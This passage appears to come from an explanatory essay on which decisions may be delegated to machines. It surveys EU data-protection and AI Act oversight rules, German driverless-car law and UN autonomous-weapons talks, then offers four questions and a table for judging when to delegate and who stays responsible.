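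Her argument is conceptual, and she offers no data of her own. The closest thing to a precedent is an American law of 1984 that replaced much of federal judges' discretion over sentences with a grid. The grid was so mechanical that officials wrote a simple computer program to apply it, and critics said judges had become "sentencing machines". This suggests that rigid rules can draw even a human judge's attention away from the defendant, though it does not show that anyone's moral perception got worse.

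Some of the evidence Van Grunsven cites also counts against human judges. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, but employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after it took effect. Meeting disabled people in court evidently did not make those judges very perceptive. Van Grunsven acknowledges the problem and tentatively suggests that AI might act as a judge's "debiasing sparring partner", flagging signs of prejudice for discussion. Her case therefore supports keeping a person who hears the defendant and decides more strongly than it supports keeping software out of the courthouse.

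### What the law requires

The main legal rules require human oversight, a particular outcome, or both. None of them requires a machine to be aware of anything.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as the refusal of a loan can. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still contest the result, give their side of the case and ask for a human to intervene, though Article 22 doesn't guarantee that the human will decide any better.

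A company might try to avoid Article 22's limits on automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify when they are part of making a contract.

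The EU's AI Act also requires oversight, and comes closest to requiring awareness, though in people. Designers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For courts, the preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Van Grunsven doubts that this offers much protection if judges gradually come to follow the software, and the example of the captains near the *Vincennes* supports her doubt. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and the courts.

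Since July 2021, Germany's road traffic law has required the accident-avoidance system of a driverless car to put human life above everything else. When every option endangers somebody's life, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The Munich planner has no information about age or gender, so it could not break this rule by weighing either. The rule doesn't apply in ordinary traffic, so it wouldn't stop an engineer from programming a car to give a frail old man extra room there. German law also requires a human supervisor who can deactivate the car, but no supervisor could step in during the last half second before a crash.

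Governments have been discussing oversight of autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the International Committee of the Red Cross soon saw broad agreement that people should keep control over a weapon's critical functions, and that by November 2015 nine states wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Governments have taken much longer to agree on what control means. The group of experts in charge of the talks works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. At the end of 2025, the group had a draft that called for human judgement and control suited to the context, but no binding agreement. It had until a review conference in November 2026 to produce its proposals.

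### Four questions before delegating

These rules say little about which decisions are suitable for a machine in the first place. The successes and failures of actual systems suggest four questions:

1. How fully can people list in advance what matters to the decision?
2. If the machine gets it wrong, will anybody find out?
3. Can somebody reverse the mistake?
4. Does the decision affect someone who is owed a reason by a person?

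The table gives rough answers for five decisions.

| Decision | Can people list what matters? | Do errors show up? | Can someone reverse them? | Does a person owe a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a vacuum cleaner for a ladybird | Nearly all of it | Needless stops do, dead beetles seldom | Not for the beetle | No |
| Blocking a credit card | Most of it | Yes, the customer complains | Yes, with a phone call | If the customer asks |
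| Braking in an emergency | Most of it | Yes, in crashes and near misses | No | Afterwards, if someone is hurt |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Only some of it | Rarely | Sometimes, if found early | Yes |
| Sentencing an offender | No | Rarely | Only partly | Yes |

An unfavourable answer does not by itself rule out delegation, because we also have to compare the machine with what would happen without it. Emergency braking is irreversible, but no person could do it in time, and a car that waited for permission would hit the child in front of it. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, so requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. If a hospital elsewhere can repeat the test before anyone operates, most of the program's mistakes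 can be reversed, and using it is probably better than having no diagnosis.

An unfavourable answer shows what kind of safeguard the decision needs. If people can't list everything that matters, they can simplify the machine's surroundings, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest with separate lanes for automated vehicles, or let the machine pass unusual cases to someone with the discretion to decide them.

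Somebody has to look for errors that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI*, Wong and Simon (2020) imagine a city that lets residents report damaged roads through an app and uses a program to rank the repairs. Poorer districts have fewer smartphones, so they send fewer reports and get fewer repairs. The program would rank the reports it received correctly, but the people with the worst roads would be the least likely to send one. An inspector who checked a random sample of streets would discover the problem within weeks.

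Wong and Simon oppose delegating any ethical judgement to machines, because doing so cuts the judgement off from its social background. Their example supports the more limited conclusion that the city can safely let a program sort the reports, as long as people remain responsible for asking whose reports are missing.

The question about reasons is the hardest to answer. A pedestrian needs only safety from a car. A prison sentence, however, condemns what the offender did, and he can reasonably expect the condemnation to come from a person who has listened to his side and could have been persuaded by it. A printed explanation from a program would not meet that expectation, even if the sentence was the right length. A refused loan falls somewhere between the two, which may be why Article 22 lets people ask for a human being instead of requiring one in every case.

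Even a good set of answers leaves open who is responsible, and the tracing condition suggests settling that before the machine starts work. An organisation can name a person who understands the system, has the power to stop it and accepts that others may blame her for what it does. She will need time to look for errors, and enough independence to report them. If nobody who understands the system will take the job on those terms, the organisation should not delegate the decision.
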